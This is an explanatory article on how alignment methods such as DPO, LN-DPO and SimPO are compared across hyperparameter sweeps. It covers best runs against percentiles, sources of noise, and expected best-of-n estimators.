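# Comparing alignment methods by their best run and by their whole hyperparameter sweep

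## Hyperparameters, sweeps and the ways to summarise them

An alignment method is a training procedure that moves a language model's answers towards what people prefer. A paper that introduces a new method usually compares it with older ones by giving each a single score. To get that score, researchers train the same model many times with different settings, such as the learning rate, and report the best result. Two methods with the same best score can still differ greatly in how easy they are to use, because one may do well under almost any sensible settings and the other only under a few that are hard to find.

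### Preference training and the DPO loss

Most of these comparisons concern preference training, which starts from a model that already answers questions. Developers make this model, called the SFT model, by supervised fine-tuning (SFT): they take a pretrained model, which only continues text, and train it further on example answers. They then collect preference pairs. Each pair has two answers to the same prompt and a label from a person or another model marking the better one.

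The older way to train a language model on these pairs uses a reward model, a network that gives any answer a numerical score. Developers train the reward model to score preferred answers higher than rejected ones, then use reinforcement learning, most often PPO (proximal policy optimisation), to make the language model produce higher-scoring answers. They subtract a penalty from the score, equal to a factor β (beta) times the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from those of the SFT model. To estimate the divergence, they sample answers from the trained model and average the log-probability of each under that model minus its log-probability under the SFT model. Without the penalty, the model can produce answers unlike any that the reward model was trained on, where high scores are unreliable. Researchers also use reward models to evaluate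 trained models, since a small reward model can score the output of hundreds of runs with little compute.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to drop the separate reward model. For any reward, the language model that best trades reward against the KL penalty has a known form: its probability for an answer is the SFT model's probability times exp(reward/β), up to a rescaling that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives β times the log of the ratio between new and old probability, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. The usual statistical model of preferences, named after Bradley and Terry, looks only at the difference between two rewards, so the prompt term cancels. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimisation, or DPO:

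$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w) - s(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad s(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The prompt is x, the preferred answer is y_w and the rejected one is y_l. π_θ is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and π_ref is the probability from a frozen reference model, normally the SFT model. The term s(y) is the log of the ratio of π_θ to π_ref for an answer y, so it is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if it has made it less likely. The loss depends on these terms only through the gap s(y_w) − s(y_l), so it can fall even when both answers become less likely, as long as the probability of the rejected one falls by a larger factor. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns β times the gap into a probability, the negative logarithm makes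 the loss small when that probability is close to 1, and 𝔼 averages over the dataset 𝒟.

At the start of training the model equals its reference, so every gap is zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training then opens a gap of 10 on some pair, a β of 0.1 gives a probability of 0.73 and a loss of 0.31. A β of 0.01 gives 0.52 and 0.64, which are barely changed from the start. Reaching a probability of 0.95 takes a gap of about 30 when β is 0.1 and about 300 when it is 0.01. A lower β therefore lets the model move further from the SFT model before the pull of the data weakens. The loss contains no explicit KL term, but *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that the KL constraint enters implicitly through the reference model.

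The learning rate sets how far each update moves the model's parameters, whereas β shapes the target of those updates. With a very small learning rate, the model ends training near the SFT model whatever β is. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) tune the two jointly in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*. Rafailov and colleagues used a learning rate of one millionth and a β of 0.1 unless they noted otherwise, and raised β to 0.5 for summarisation. Someone who copies such values from a paper or code library without searching further is using a default configuration.

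### Sweeps and their best runs

The learning rate and β are hyperparameters, which are settings that a developer chooses before training and that are not learned during it. A configuration is one complete choice of hyperparameter values, and a run is one training of a model with one configuration and one random seed. A sweep is a set of runs that tries many configurations of one method. If it covers every combination of some listed values, it is a grid. For example, Mahadik and colleagues trained each of five Qwen3 models with learning rates of 1, 2 and 4 millionths and β values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. This grid has nine configurations per model, and they added a few more at each size. Whoever runs a grid also chooses its range, and none of these nine configurations has a β as high as the original default of 0.1.

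Reporting the best run of a sweep can be reasonable, because a run with a badly chosen learning rate reveals little about the method, and a company would deploy only one of the resulting models. However, Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO*, describe a common practice of comparing the best variant of a new method, found by grid search, with a baseline that uses fixed default settings. This gives the new method an advantage unrelated to its loss function. Even if both methods get a full search, they argue, the comparison does not help a user with a fixed tuning budget, meaning the number of configurations or the amount of compute that the user can use for search. Their own experiments took about 86,000 GPU-hours, which few users could repeat for their own models.

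### An invented sweep of two methods

Suppose that a researcher sweeps two methods with eight configurations each and scores every run out of 100. All the numbers are invented.

- Method A: 60, 52, 50, 45, 40, 38, 35, 30
- Method B: 58, 57, 56, 55, 54, 53, 52, 50

| Summary | Definition | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | Score of the best run | **60** | 58 |
| Top-25% pool | All runs in the best quarter, taken together (here, the average of two) | 56 | **57.5** |
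| 75th-percentile run | The single run that scores better than three quarters of its method's other runs | 52 | **57** |
| Median | Midpoint of the ranked scores | 42.5 | **54.5** |
| Mean | Average of all scores | 43.8 | **54.4** |

With only eight runs, none sits exactly at the 75th percentile. The second best run beats six of the other seven and the third best beats only five, so the one to use is the second best, which is the lower of the two runs in the top quarter.

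A has the better best run, but B is better everywhere else, and both results are correct. The best run shows what a method can reach, so a laboratory that will run all eight configurations and keep the winner should choose A. A student who can do only one run, and doesn't know which configuration is good, should choose B. Of the 64 ways to pair a run of A with a run of B, B wins 53 and A wins 9, with two ties. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) recommend a similar criterion for comparing whole training pipelines, including tuning, which is the probability that one algorithm beats another in a single run.

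The 75th-percentile run represents the result a user might get after tuning with some success but without finding the best configuration. Ahrabian and colleagues compare methods at both this run and the best run. They also pool the top 1%, 10% and 25% of runs to see how properties such as answer length and KL divergence change as weaker configurations are included. In a sweep of a hundred runs, the top 1% is just the best run, while the top 25% mixes very good runs with decent ones, and its average can hide the difference between them.

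The median and the mean both describe a run picked at random from the sweep, but the mean is more sensitive to very bad runs. If B's worst run had collapsed to zero, B's mean would drop from 54.4 to 48.1 and its median would not change. Which is better depends on whether the user loses anything to a collapsed run beyond the time it takes to notice it.

A plot of the full distribution keeps all of this information. It shows that A wins because of a single run, eight points above its next best, and that all of B's runs lie within eight points of one another. It can also include a reference line at the SFT model's score, as Ahrabian and colleagues do in theirs. If the invented SFT model scored 44, half of A's runs would have made the model worse than no preference training, and none of B's would. However, a distribution does not rank methods by itself. Two other summaries give a single number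 and still take account of search. Expected best-of-n is the average best score found by someone who tries n randomly drawn configurations. Regret is the distance between a chosen configuration and the best one, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Every summary that takes account of runs below the peak is much more sensitive than the peak to which configurations the researcher included. Suppose the researcher adds eight runs of B with a learning rate that is far too high, each scoring 20. B's peak is still 58, and its 75th-percentile run drops only to 55. But its mean falls to 37.2 and its median to 35, both now below A's, although method B hasn't changed. Ahrabian and colleagues widened their ranges until performance levelled off or varied extremely, which is a sensible rule but still a matter of judgement. A grid also gives each configuration equal weight, while real users begin near published values,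 so a median over a wide grid probably understates the performance they will get.

### Configurations, seeds and evaluation noise

So far we have treated each score as exact. In practice, the scores in a sweep differ for several reasons, and papers often group these reasons together as "variance".

Spread over configurations comes from the settings themselves, and it can be large. In the sweep by Mahadik and colleagues, the best and worst DPO configurations of a 4-billion-parameter model were about 295 Elo points apart. Elo is a rating system borrowed from chess in which the difference between two ratings determines the probability of winning, so a 295-point gap means the best configuration would beat the worst in an estimated 84.5% of comparisons. The improvement from the SFT model to DPO was smaller, at 176 points, and the worst configurations scored below the SFT model.

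Spread over seeds is the variation in scores when the same configuration is trained repeatedly with only the random seed changed. The seed affects, for example, the order of the training examples and the starting values of new parameters. *Signal and Noise* (2025) defines seed noise as the standard deviation of the final scores over such repeats, after averaging each run's last few checkpoints. It can be small in preference training. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points over three seeds, against a gain of 3.9 to 4.6 points for its new method over ordinary DPO. But three seeds give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, and a configuration that is close to unstable may well vary more than the ones in a paper's main table. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, the variance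 between runs that differed only in their seed was about twice the sampling variance. When a paper trains each configuration once, an error bar based only on sampling leaves out seed variance, the larger of the two.

To separate the spread caused by seeds from the spread caused by configurations, a researcher has to run several seeds of every configuration. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) calculates a figure for each. The seed figure is the standard deviation across seeds within each configuration, averaged over all configurations. The configuration figure is the standard deviation of the configurations' mean scores. For the larger of two GPT-2 models, the seed figure ranged from 0.14 to 0.31 and the configuration figure from 0.26 to 0.58, so seeds accounted for about half as much spread as configurations. For the smaller model under the strictest privacy setting, both were 0.06. The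 scores measured how well fine-tuned models protected private data, so the ratio may be different for alignment, but the same calculation would work. Mahadik and colleagues acknowledge that they used one training seed per configuration, so an unknown part of their 295 points is seed noise.

The variation among the winners of repeated searches is different from the variation within a single search, though the two often go by similar names. Bouthillier and colleagues measured the former by repeating an entire hyperparameter search 20 times, with up to 200 trials in each. On average, the final tuned score varied about as much as it did when they changed only the model's random initial weights. This variation can be small even if the scores within each search differ enormously.

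Evaluation noise arises after training. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits it into prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, and data noise, which comes from the particular questions in the test. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, the score of a model that solves half of them has a standard error of 4 points, and the gap between two such models must reach 11 points to be significant at the 5% level. Comparing the models question by question and averaging over repeated answers lowers the threshold to between 2 and 4 points. If the invented scores above came from a test of this size, with one answer per question, A's lead of 60 to 58 could easily be noise, while B's 12-point lead at the median would be much harder to explain that way.

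Seeds and evaluation noise affect the peak most, because it is a maximum. If eight runs had equal true quality and independent errors with a standard deviation of 4 points, the best score would be 5.7 points too high on average, and the bias would grow with a larger sweep. Runs that answer the same questions share part of their error, which reduces the bias but does not remove it. A's 60 may reflect a good configuration or a lucky run, and the sweep alone cannot show which. To find out, the researcher would have to retrain the winning configuration with new seeds and score it on questions not used to choose it.

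## DPO, LN-DPO and SimPO over one sweep

Ahrabian and colleagues trained the same language model with many configurations of DPO and two related methods, LN-DPO and SimPO. The best runs of the three methods scored almost the same, with SimPO slightly ahead. At the 75th percentile of runs, both newer methods beat DPO by a clear margin. The quality ranking was the same at both points, but the size of the gaps changed. Differences in the loss functions and in the hyperparameter grids may both have contributed to that change.

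### The three losses

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so longer answers tend to have lower log-probabilities. LN-DPO and SimPO correct for this by dividing the sum by the number of tokens, which is called length normalisation.

All three methods minimise the average of −log σ(m) over the preference pairs. They differ in the margin m, which measures how strongly the model in training favours the preferred answer:

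$$
\begin{aligned}
m_{\text{DPO}} &= \beta\, s(y_w) - \beta\, s(y_l)\\[4pt]
m_{\text{LN-DPO}} &= \frac{\beta}{\lvert y_w\rvert}\, s(y_w) - \frac{\beta}{\lvert y_l\rvert}\, s(y_l)\\[4pt]
m_{\text{SimPO}} &= \frac{\beta}{\lvert y_w\rvert}\log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{\lvert y_l\rvert}\log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) - \gamma
\end{aligned}
$$

Here |y| is the number of tokens in an answer, and s(y) is the same log-ratio as in the DPO loss above. LN-DPO replaces DPO's total change with the average change per token. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) also drops the reference model. Its loss compares the average log-probabilities per token of the two answers and subtracts a constant γ (gamma), the target margin by which the preferred answer should score higher.

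The gradient shows why length matters. For any of these losses, the gradient on one pair is −σ(−m) times the gradient of m. σ(−m) is large when the model ranks the pair wrongly and shrinks as the margin grows. In DPO, the gradient of m contains one term for every token, so a 300-token answer contributes three times as many terms as a 100-token answer. Meng and colleagues argue that long answers can therefore dominate training. Dividing each answer's sum of terms by its length gives the two answers equal weight.

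If the preferred answers in the training data tend to be longer, the unnormalised loss can train the model to favour length in itself. Meng and colleagues measured this by correlating the length of held-out answers with the average log-probability the trained model gave them. The rank correlation was 0.82 for SimPO without length normalisation, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for full SimPO. DPO falls in between because its reference model also gives long answers low log-probabilities, and subtracting these removes part of the effect of length.

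### Why β is larger after length normalisation

A β of 0.1 is common for DPO but would be far too small for LN-DPO. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of each token in a 200-token preferred answer by 0.05 and lowered that of each token in a 100-token rejected answer by 0.05. The total changes are +10 and −5. DPO with a β of 0.1 then has a margin of 1.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.82 that the preferred answer wins. LN-DPO averages the changes over each answer's tokens before comparing them, so the difference is only 0.1. With the same β, its margin is 0.01 and the probability is about 0.50, almost the same as before training. LN-DPO would need a β of 15 to reach a margin of 1.5.

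When both answers have the same length L, LN-DPO with a given β has exactly the same loss as DPO with β/L. Ahrabian and colleagues found most of their best LN-DPO models at β values between 1 and 2, which for pairs of 100-token answers is equivalent to DPO with a β between 0.01 and 0.02. They recommend 0.05 for DPO, so for equal-length pairs longer than 40 tokens, LN-DPO's whole good range is equivalent to a lower β than that. This makes LN-DPO's greater stability harder to explain, because DPO was least stable in their sweep at similarly low β, though it also scored highest there. The difference in stability must come from something else, such as how length normalisation treats pairs of unequal length or which configurations the two grids contained.

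With Adam, the optimiser that Meng and colleagues used, the smaller gradient from length normalisation mostly does not act like a lower learning rate. Adam divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so multiplying every gradient by the same constant hardly changes the updates. Length normalisation does change the relative weight of long and short answers and the point at which σ(−m) becomes small.

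### The target margin in SimPO

DPO also has a target margin, but it is implicit. When its ratios are written out, DPO's loss depends on β times the difference between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers under the trained model, minus β times the same difference under the reference model. Meng and colleagues point out that the reference term acts as a margin that varies from pair to pair. If the reference model, which is the SFT model, already favours the preferred answer, the trained model has to favour it by more. SimPO replaces these separate margins with one constant.

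SimPO's margin reaches zero when the gap in average log-probability between the preferred and rejected answers equals γ/β. Ahrabian and colleagues recommend a β of 1.0 and a γ of 1.2, so the gap must be 1.2, which means the preferred answer's typical token is about 3.3 times as probable as the rejected answer's. If β is 1.5 and γ is unchanged, the factor is about 2.2. With β at 1.0, a model that starts with a gap of only 0.1 has a margin of −1.1 and a loss of 1.39, twice the 0.69 at which DPO starts.

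Meng and colleagues removed these components one at a time. They scored the models on AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with its own answers, using the win rate corrected for answer length. They did the supervised fine-tuning for the Mistral-Base models themselves, and started the Mistral-Instruct models from the released chat model.

| Loss | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct |
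|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 |
| DPO with length normalisation (LN-DPO) | 21.0 | 21.7 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 |
| SimPO with γ = 0 | 16.8 | 30.9 |
| SimPO without length normalisation | 11.9 | 19.1 |

SimPO depends heavily on length normalisation in both settings, while γ matters much more in the first. Adding length normalisation to DPO gained 5.9 points in one setting and lost 5.1 in the other. Meng and colleagues attribute this difference to the data, since Mistral-Base was trained on pairs with a strong length bias, whereas the preferred and rejected answers for Mistral-Instruct had similar lengths. LN-DPO therefore does not improve on DPO for every dataset, and a sweep on one dataset cannot show that it does.

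SimPO doesn't use a reference model, so training took roughly 20% less time and used about 10% less GPU memory than an ordinary DPO implementation. A user with a fixed budget of GPU-hours could try five SimPO configurations for every four of DPO. The disadvantage is that nothing in SimPO's loss ties the model to its starting point. Meng and colleagues saw no collapse when they tuned SimPO properly, but they acknowledge that the model could in principle reach a low loss while its answers get worse.

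### How the sweep was set up

Ahrabian and colleagues trained Phi-3 Medium, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, on SafeRLHF, a dataset of paired answers with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. They tested it on prompts from HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations that Anthropic built to train helpful and harmless assistants. They deliberately used different datasets for training and testing because users rarely ask a model the questions it was trained on.

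The judge was OpenAssistant's *oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b-epoch-2.5* (2023), a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters. None of the three methods trains against a reward model, so the trained models could not learn to exploit this one directly.

Ahrabian and colleagues gave each method its own grid, with five values of β for DPO and 24 pairs of β and γ for SimPO. All three methods used the same learning rates, which came from the range used for supervised fine-tuning.

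### Best runs and 75th-percentile runs

The best DPO run had a mean score of 1.6. The best LN-DPO run scored 0.3% higher and the best SimPO run 2.7% higher. These percentages are hard to interpret because the zero of a reward model's scale is usually arbitrary. Adding 10 to every score would shrink the percentages without changing any comparison. The differences are about 0.005 and 0.04 points. If the reward model's scores follow the Bradley–Terry model, a difference of 0.04 means that the higher-scoring answer wins about 51% of the time.

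Head-to-head comparisons are easier to interpret. The judge scores two models' answers to each prompt, and the higher score wins. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from the published win rates. The final column gives the number of independent prompts needed for a lead of that size to be significant at the 5% level.

| Comparison with DPO | Runs compared | Wins (%) | DPO wins (%) | Lead (points) | Prompts needed |
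|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | Best | 51.12 | 47.51 | 3.61 | 2,900 |
| SimPO | 75th percentile | 54.34 | 44.33 | 10.01 | 370 |
| LN-DPO | Best | 49.47 | 49.04 | 0.43 | 205,000 |
| LN-DPO | 75th percentile | 51.77 | 45.72 | 6.05 | 1,020 |

LN-DPO's best run beats DPO's by only 0.43 points, a practical tie because no ordinary test set could detect the difference. SimPO's best run beats DPO's by 3.61 points, a small lead that would show up in a test of a few thousand prompts. At the 75th percentile, SimPO's lead over DPO is nearly three times as large, and LN-DPO's is six points. These figures suggest that a user who tunes with moderate success would do better with either length-normalised method than with DPO.

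The wins at the 75th percentile are clear but moderate. Excluding ties, SimPO's answer beats DPO's on 55% of prompts, compared with 52% when each method's best run is used. The Elo gap grows from about 13 points between the best runs to about 35 at the 75th percentile. Both gaps are small compared with the 295 points between the best and worst DPO configurations tested by Mahadik and colleagues. They used a different model and evaluation, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but the difference suggests that choosing a good configuration can matter more than choosing among these three methods.

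The near-tie between the best runs also contrasts with the original SimPO results. In four settings, Meng and colleagues' best SimPO runs scored 3.8 to 6.4 points higher on AlpacaEval 2 than their best DPO runs. One explanation they offer for smaller gaps is that the choice of loss matters less with strong starting models and better preference data. When they relabelled the data for a Llama 3 model with a better reward model, DPO and SimPO both had a raw win rate of 47.5%, although SimPO's length-corrected win rate was still higher.

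### How scores vary with β

Ahrabian and colleagues also plotted every run against its value of β. For DPO, lower values of β led to higher scores and a wider spread. They interpret the spread as instability and recommend a β of 0.05 as the best balance. By this judge's scores, preference training made some DPO models worse than the SFT model.

The DPO loss may explain this pattern. A high β keeps the trained model close to the SFT model, so runs with very different learning rates produce similar models. With a low β, how far the model moves depends on the learning rate and the length of training, so some runs improve a great deal while others move too far. The low β settings that produce the best DPO run are therefore also the ones where a poor choice of the other hyperparameters does the most harm.

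LN-DPO varied less from run to run. Ahrabian and colleagues started with SimPO's range of β for LN-DPO, then extended it downwards when lower values did better. SimPO also varied little across β and γ. Its scores rose on average as β fell, and its best models had γ between 1.0 and 1.4.

Its best values of β were lower than the 2.0 to 2.5 that Meng and colleagues had recommended. Ahrabian and colleagues think this is because their training answers had a different average length. That fits the formula if their answers were shorter, because the same total change in log-probability is then divided by fewer tokens. The change per token is larger, so a smaller β produces the same margin. Length normalisation makes β less dependent on answer length within a dataset, but the best value can still differ between datasets.

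### Answer length and KL divergence

Ahrabian and colleagues measured answer length and KL divergence over pools of runs, but their head-to-head results come from the single 75th-percentile run. A pool can have a short average length even if the 75th-percentile run produces long answers, so the head-to-head results are not direct evidence about the pools.

Both length-normalised methods shortened the answers, and Ahrabian and colleagues give this as one of their reasons for preferring SimPO. In Meng and colleagues' experiments, however, SimPO's answers on AlpacaEval 2 were up to 26% longer than DPO's, and they were shorter in only one of four settings. Length normalisation removes the advantage that long answers have in training, but the length of the resulting answers also depends on the data and the prompts.

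KL divergence was the only measure on which the methods' order reversed between the best runs and the top-10% pool. DPO's best run had moved further from the SFT model than the best runs of LN-DPO and SimPO, but in the pool DPO's runs were closer to the SFT model than theirs. DPO's behaviour at low β could explain both results, because the best run there may have moved far from the SFT model while most of the other good runs stayed close to it.

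The reversal may be unreliable because the DPO pool is small. If each grid included eight combinations of shared settings such as the learning rate, DPO would have 40 runs and SimPO 192. The top 10% would then be four runs for DPO and 19 for SimPO, so a single unusual DPO run could move its average considerably. A low KL divergence is useful for preserving the SFT model's other abilities, but it doesn't measure quality, since a run that has learned almost nothing also has one.

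### The advantage of a larger grid at the peak

Whatever the number of shared settings, SimPO had 4.8 times as many configurations as DPO, because it has a second hyperparameter of its own. The best of many runs tends to beat the best of a few even if all of them come from the same distribution. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for the expected maximum of n independent draws from a normal distribution, in standard deviations above the mean:

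$$\mathbb{E}[\max] \approx \big(0.2069\,\ln(\ln n) + 0.942\big)^4$$

The expected maximum of 40 draws from a standard normal distribution is 2.16, and that of 192 draws is 2.73. SimPO's best run would therefore have an expected lead of 0.57 standard deviations even if the two methods were identical. If scores had a standard deviation of 0.076 points on the judge's scale, this would be enough to produce SimPO's whole lead of 0.043 points. If the shared settings did not multiply the grids, the expected maxima would be 1.16 for five runs and 1.95 for 24, and SimPO's expected lead would rise to 0.79 standard deviations.

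Real sweeps do not follow this model closely. Two SimPO runs that differ only slightly in γ will get similar scores, so 192 such runs offer fewer independent chances of a high score than 192 random draws. Scores may also have a ceiling, which would bring the best runs of both methods closer together. The calculation shows that the size of the grid could produce a lead this large between the best runs, but not that it did. The original SimPO comparison had a similar imbalance, testing 12 pairs of β and γ for SimPO and three values of β for DPO.

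The 75th-percentile run is almost free of this problem. In samples from one normal distribution, it lies on average about 0.7 standard deviations above the mean, whether there are 40 runs or 192. More runs make its position more precise without raising it. The larger grid therefore cannot explain why SimPO's lead grew from 3.61 points at the peak to 10.01 at the 75th percentile. With only 40 runs, SimPO's lead at the peak would probably have been smaller, and the difference between the two leads greater.

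A second hyperparameter also means more runs for the user. Someone with enough compute for 40 runs could complete the whole DPO grid but only about a fifth of the SimPO grid. Comparing the best of 40 with the best of 192 hides this difference, and so does comparing percentiles, because both assume the full sweep has been run.

### Learning rates and the choice of range

Badly chosen configurations affect the 75th percentile more than the peak, so the shared learning rates matter here. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually works best with a much higher learning rate than preference training. Meng and colleagues, for example, used 2e-5 for SFT and searched only between 3e-7 and 1e-6 for preference training. A range chosen for SFT may therefore include values that are too high for DPO.

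To calculate the effect of such values, suppose that 40 DPO runs would have normally distributed scores, but too high a learning rate ruins some of them. The table gives the expected values of two summaries of the scores, in standard deviations above the mean of the usable runs.

| Share of runs ruined | Best run | 75th-percentile run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.16 | 0.67 |
| A quarter | 2.04 | 0.43 |
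| Half | 1.87 | 0.00 |

If half of the runs are ruined, the 75th-percentile run of the whole sweep is only the median of the usable runs. Its score drops by 0.67 standard deviations, while the best run's score drops by 0.29. A learning-rate range that suited SimPO better than DPO would therefore produce the pattern that Ahrabian and colleagues observed, with a near-tie between the best runs and a clear gap lower in the sweep.

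High learning rates harm SimPO too, so whether this happened depends on how differently the methods respond to them. A learning rate of 1e-5 can make a SimPO model repeat itself or write incoherent sentences. If high rates ruin the same share of runs for each method, the scores of the 75th-percentile runs all drop together and the comparison doesn't change much. Comparing the methods separately at each learning rate would settle the question. If SimPO's larger lead remained at the low rates people normally use for DPO, it would come from the loss function. If the lead appeared only at high rates, it would mean SimPO tolerates learning rates that an informed user would avoid.

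Even then, the lead would have some value, because people who adapt a new model cannot always know the right learning rate, and a method that tolerates a poor choice saves them runs. But published experience has narrowed the sensible range for DPO, and a percentile over a wide range does not reflect that.

Ahrabian and colleagues stopped widening their ranges when they reached a plateau or extreme variance, which partly answers objections of this kind. They are unlikely to have missed a much better value of β for DPO, and this supports their comparison of best runs. It supports the percentile comparison less, because a range that contains the best value can also contain many bad ones.

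The stopping rule may add to the difference. If a method reaches a plateau, the grid ends among configurations that work about equally well, but if it becomes unstable, the grid ends among configurations with very uneven results. DPO's spread widened as β fell, so a rule that continues until the variance is extreme will tend to include some of its worst runs. The rule wasn't designed to disadvantage DPO, and the instability is real, but how much it lowers the 75th percentile depends on how many of the grid's values lie in the unstable region.

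The spacing of values has a similar effect on the plots of β. In the grids of Meng and colleagues, the largest β for DPO was ten times the smallest, while the two values for SimPO differed by a factor of 1.25. SimPO would look less sensitive to β over those grids because its β hardly changed. A fair comparison of sensitivity would vary β by the same factor around each method's best value.

### Selection on the test set and the choice of judge

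Ahrabian and colleagues selected the best runs with the same test set and judge they used to report results. Picking the highest scores this way biases them upward, and the bias is greater for SimPO because it had more runs.

Luck raises the score of the 75th-percentile run much less than that of the best run. If quality and noise are both normally distributed, the expected luck in a selected run's score is proportional to how far the score is above average. By the figures above, the 75th-percentile run would have about 31% as much luck as the best of 40 runs and about 25% as much as the best of 192. The amount at the 75th percentile would be nearly the same for both methods if their noise was similar. Selection on the test set therefore weakens the evidence about best runs more than the evidence about the 75th percentile.

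The judge is a separate problem, which more prompts or runs would not solve. It is a reward model that OpenAssistant uploaded in April 2023, more than a year before Ahrabian and colleagues first released their paper, and it has about a tenth as many parameters as the model whose answers it scored. If its scores are systematically biased by length, the ranking will be affected, because length is one of the ways the three methods differ. A bias towards short answers would exaggerate the benefit of length normalisation at every percentile, and a bias towards long answers would hide some of it. Rescoring the 75th-percentile runs with a stronger reward model, or with people, would take little work compared with the original sweep.

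### Using the recommended settings elsewhere

Ahrabian and colleagues conclude that SimPO is the best of the three to start with and that LN-DPO is usually second. For SimPO, they suggest a β of 1.0 or 1.5 and a γ of about 1.2. This is reasonable advice for someone training a similar model on similar data. SimPO had the best run and the best 75th-percentile run. The objections about grid size and selection on the test set apply mainly to the best-run result.

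For other models and data, the evidence is weaker. Low variance over a grid means that nearby values work about equally well on one dataset, but the same values may not work on the next. Meng and colleagues used a β of 2.0 or 2.5 and a γ from 0.3 to 1.6 in their four original settings. When they changed only the reward model that labelled the training pairs for Llama 3, they raised β to 10 and γ to 3. Both recommendations come from careful tuning of the same loss, yet someone who copied one without further search could end up far from the other.

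## The expected best result of a limited search

Someone who adapts a new model often has to search for hyperparameters again, usually with far fewer runs than the researchers who published the method. Expected best-of-n is the average best score from n randomly drawn configurations. It estimates the score such a user will get, and researchers can calculate it from scores they already have. Here n is the number of trained models, whereas in alignment papers "best-of-n" often means sampling n answers from one model and keeping the best.

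### Logistic regression and a convolutional network

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) introduced this measure to language research in *Show Your Work*, with an example in which the ranking depends on the size of the search. They trained two classifiers, each with 50 random hyperparameter configurations, to sort sentences into five classes from very negative to very positive. One was logistic regression, a linear model that used counts of words and short phrases. The other was a convolutional neural network, which passes learned filters over a sequence of word vectors.

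| | Logistic regression | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameters searched | Penalty type, regularisation strength (0 to 1), phrase lengths, removal of common words, word weighting, stopping tolerance | Largest filter size (3 to 6), number of filters (64 to 512), dropout (0 to 0.5), learning rate (1e-6 to 1e-1) |
| Best validation accuracy | 39.8% | **40.5%** |
| Time per run | 1.56 seconds on a CPU | 39 seconds on a GPU |

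The network had the more accurate best runs, but logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy for budgets of up to about ten configurations. The network was ahead only with larger budgets. A likely reason is that the network's learning rate ranged over five orders of magnitude, so many random draws would have been far from a good value.

The network's win at large budgets is less certain than it looks from the curves. The validation set has 1,101 sentences, so a gap of 0.7 points is about eight sentences, and each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points. But earlier studies found that a well-tuned network does better on this kind of task, which makes the result more believable than it would be from these 100 runs alone.

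Counting configurations also leaves out a large difference in running time. On the hardware that Dodge and colleagues used, one network run took as long as 25 runs of logistic regression. All 50 logistic regression runs would take 78 seconds one after another. The network needed 16 runs, or more than ten minutes, for its expected accuracy to reach 39.5%. For a user with little time, logistic regression therefore stays ahead for much longer than ten configurations would suggest.

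In another comparison, Dodge and colleagues measured the budget in time. They tested a sentiment classifier with each of three kinds of word representation: GloVe, which assigns each word a fixed vector; ELMo, a pretrained language model that they left unchanged; and ELMo with further training on the task. GloVe was the best choice for budgets under two hours, unchanged ELMo for budgets between about six hours and a day, and further-trained ELMo for much longer budgets, such as ten days. An earlier paper had recommended leaving ELMo unchanged, but that was the best choice only for the middle range of budgets.

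The same curves can show how much search it would take to reproduce a published score. On SciTail, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, a word-overlap baseline needed two random configurations to match its published accuracy in expectation, while the model proposed by the dataset's creators needed 20. For BiDAF, a question-answering model, matching the published score took 55 configurations and 18 GPU-days. Dodge and colleagues suspected that the original researchers had tuned these models by hand, though none had described doing so.

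### Calculating the curve from a sweep

Let F(v) be the probability that one random configuration scores v or less. The best of n independent draws scores v or less only if all n of them do, which has probability F(v)ⁿ. Dodge and colleagues replaced F with the proportions seen in the sweep. If N runs are sorted from worst to best, a share i/N of them score no higher than the i-th run. The i-th score, x₍ᵢ₎, is therefore the best of n draws with probability (i/N)ⁿ − ((i−1)/N)ⁿ, and the estimate is the weighted sum

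$$
\hat V_n=\sum_{i=1}^{N}x_{(i)}\left[\left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^n-\left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right)^n\right]
$$

For n = 1, every run has the same weight, so the result is the mean. As n grows, the weight moves towards the highest scores.

This formula describes a search that can draw the same run more than once. Eight draws from a sweep of eight runs include only about 5.3 different runs on average, and 34% of such searches miss the best one. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the estimate is too low on average whenever n is greater than 1 and the scores vary. They gave an unbiased alternative, which averages the best score over every possible set of n different runs:

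$$
\hat U_n=\sum_{i=n}^{N}x_{(i)}\,\frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}
$$

The denominator is the number of ways to choose n runs from N. The numerator counts those sets in which the i-th run is the best, since the other n − 1 runs must come from the i − 1 runs ranked below it. The estimate is unbiased because any n runs from a random search are themselves a random search of size n.

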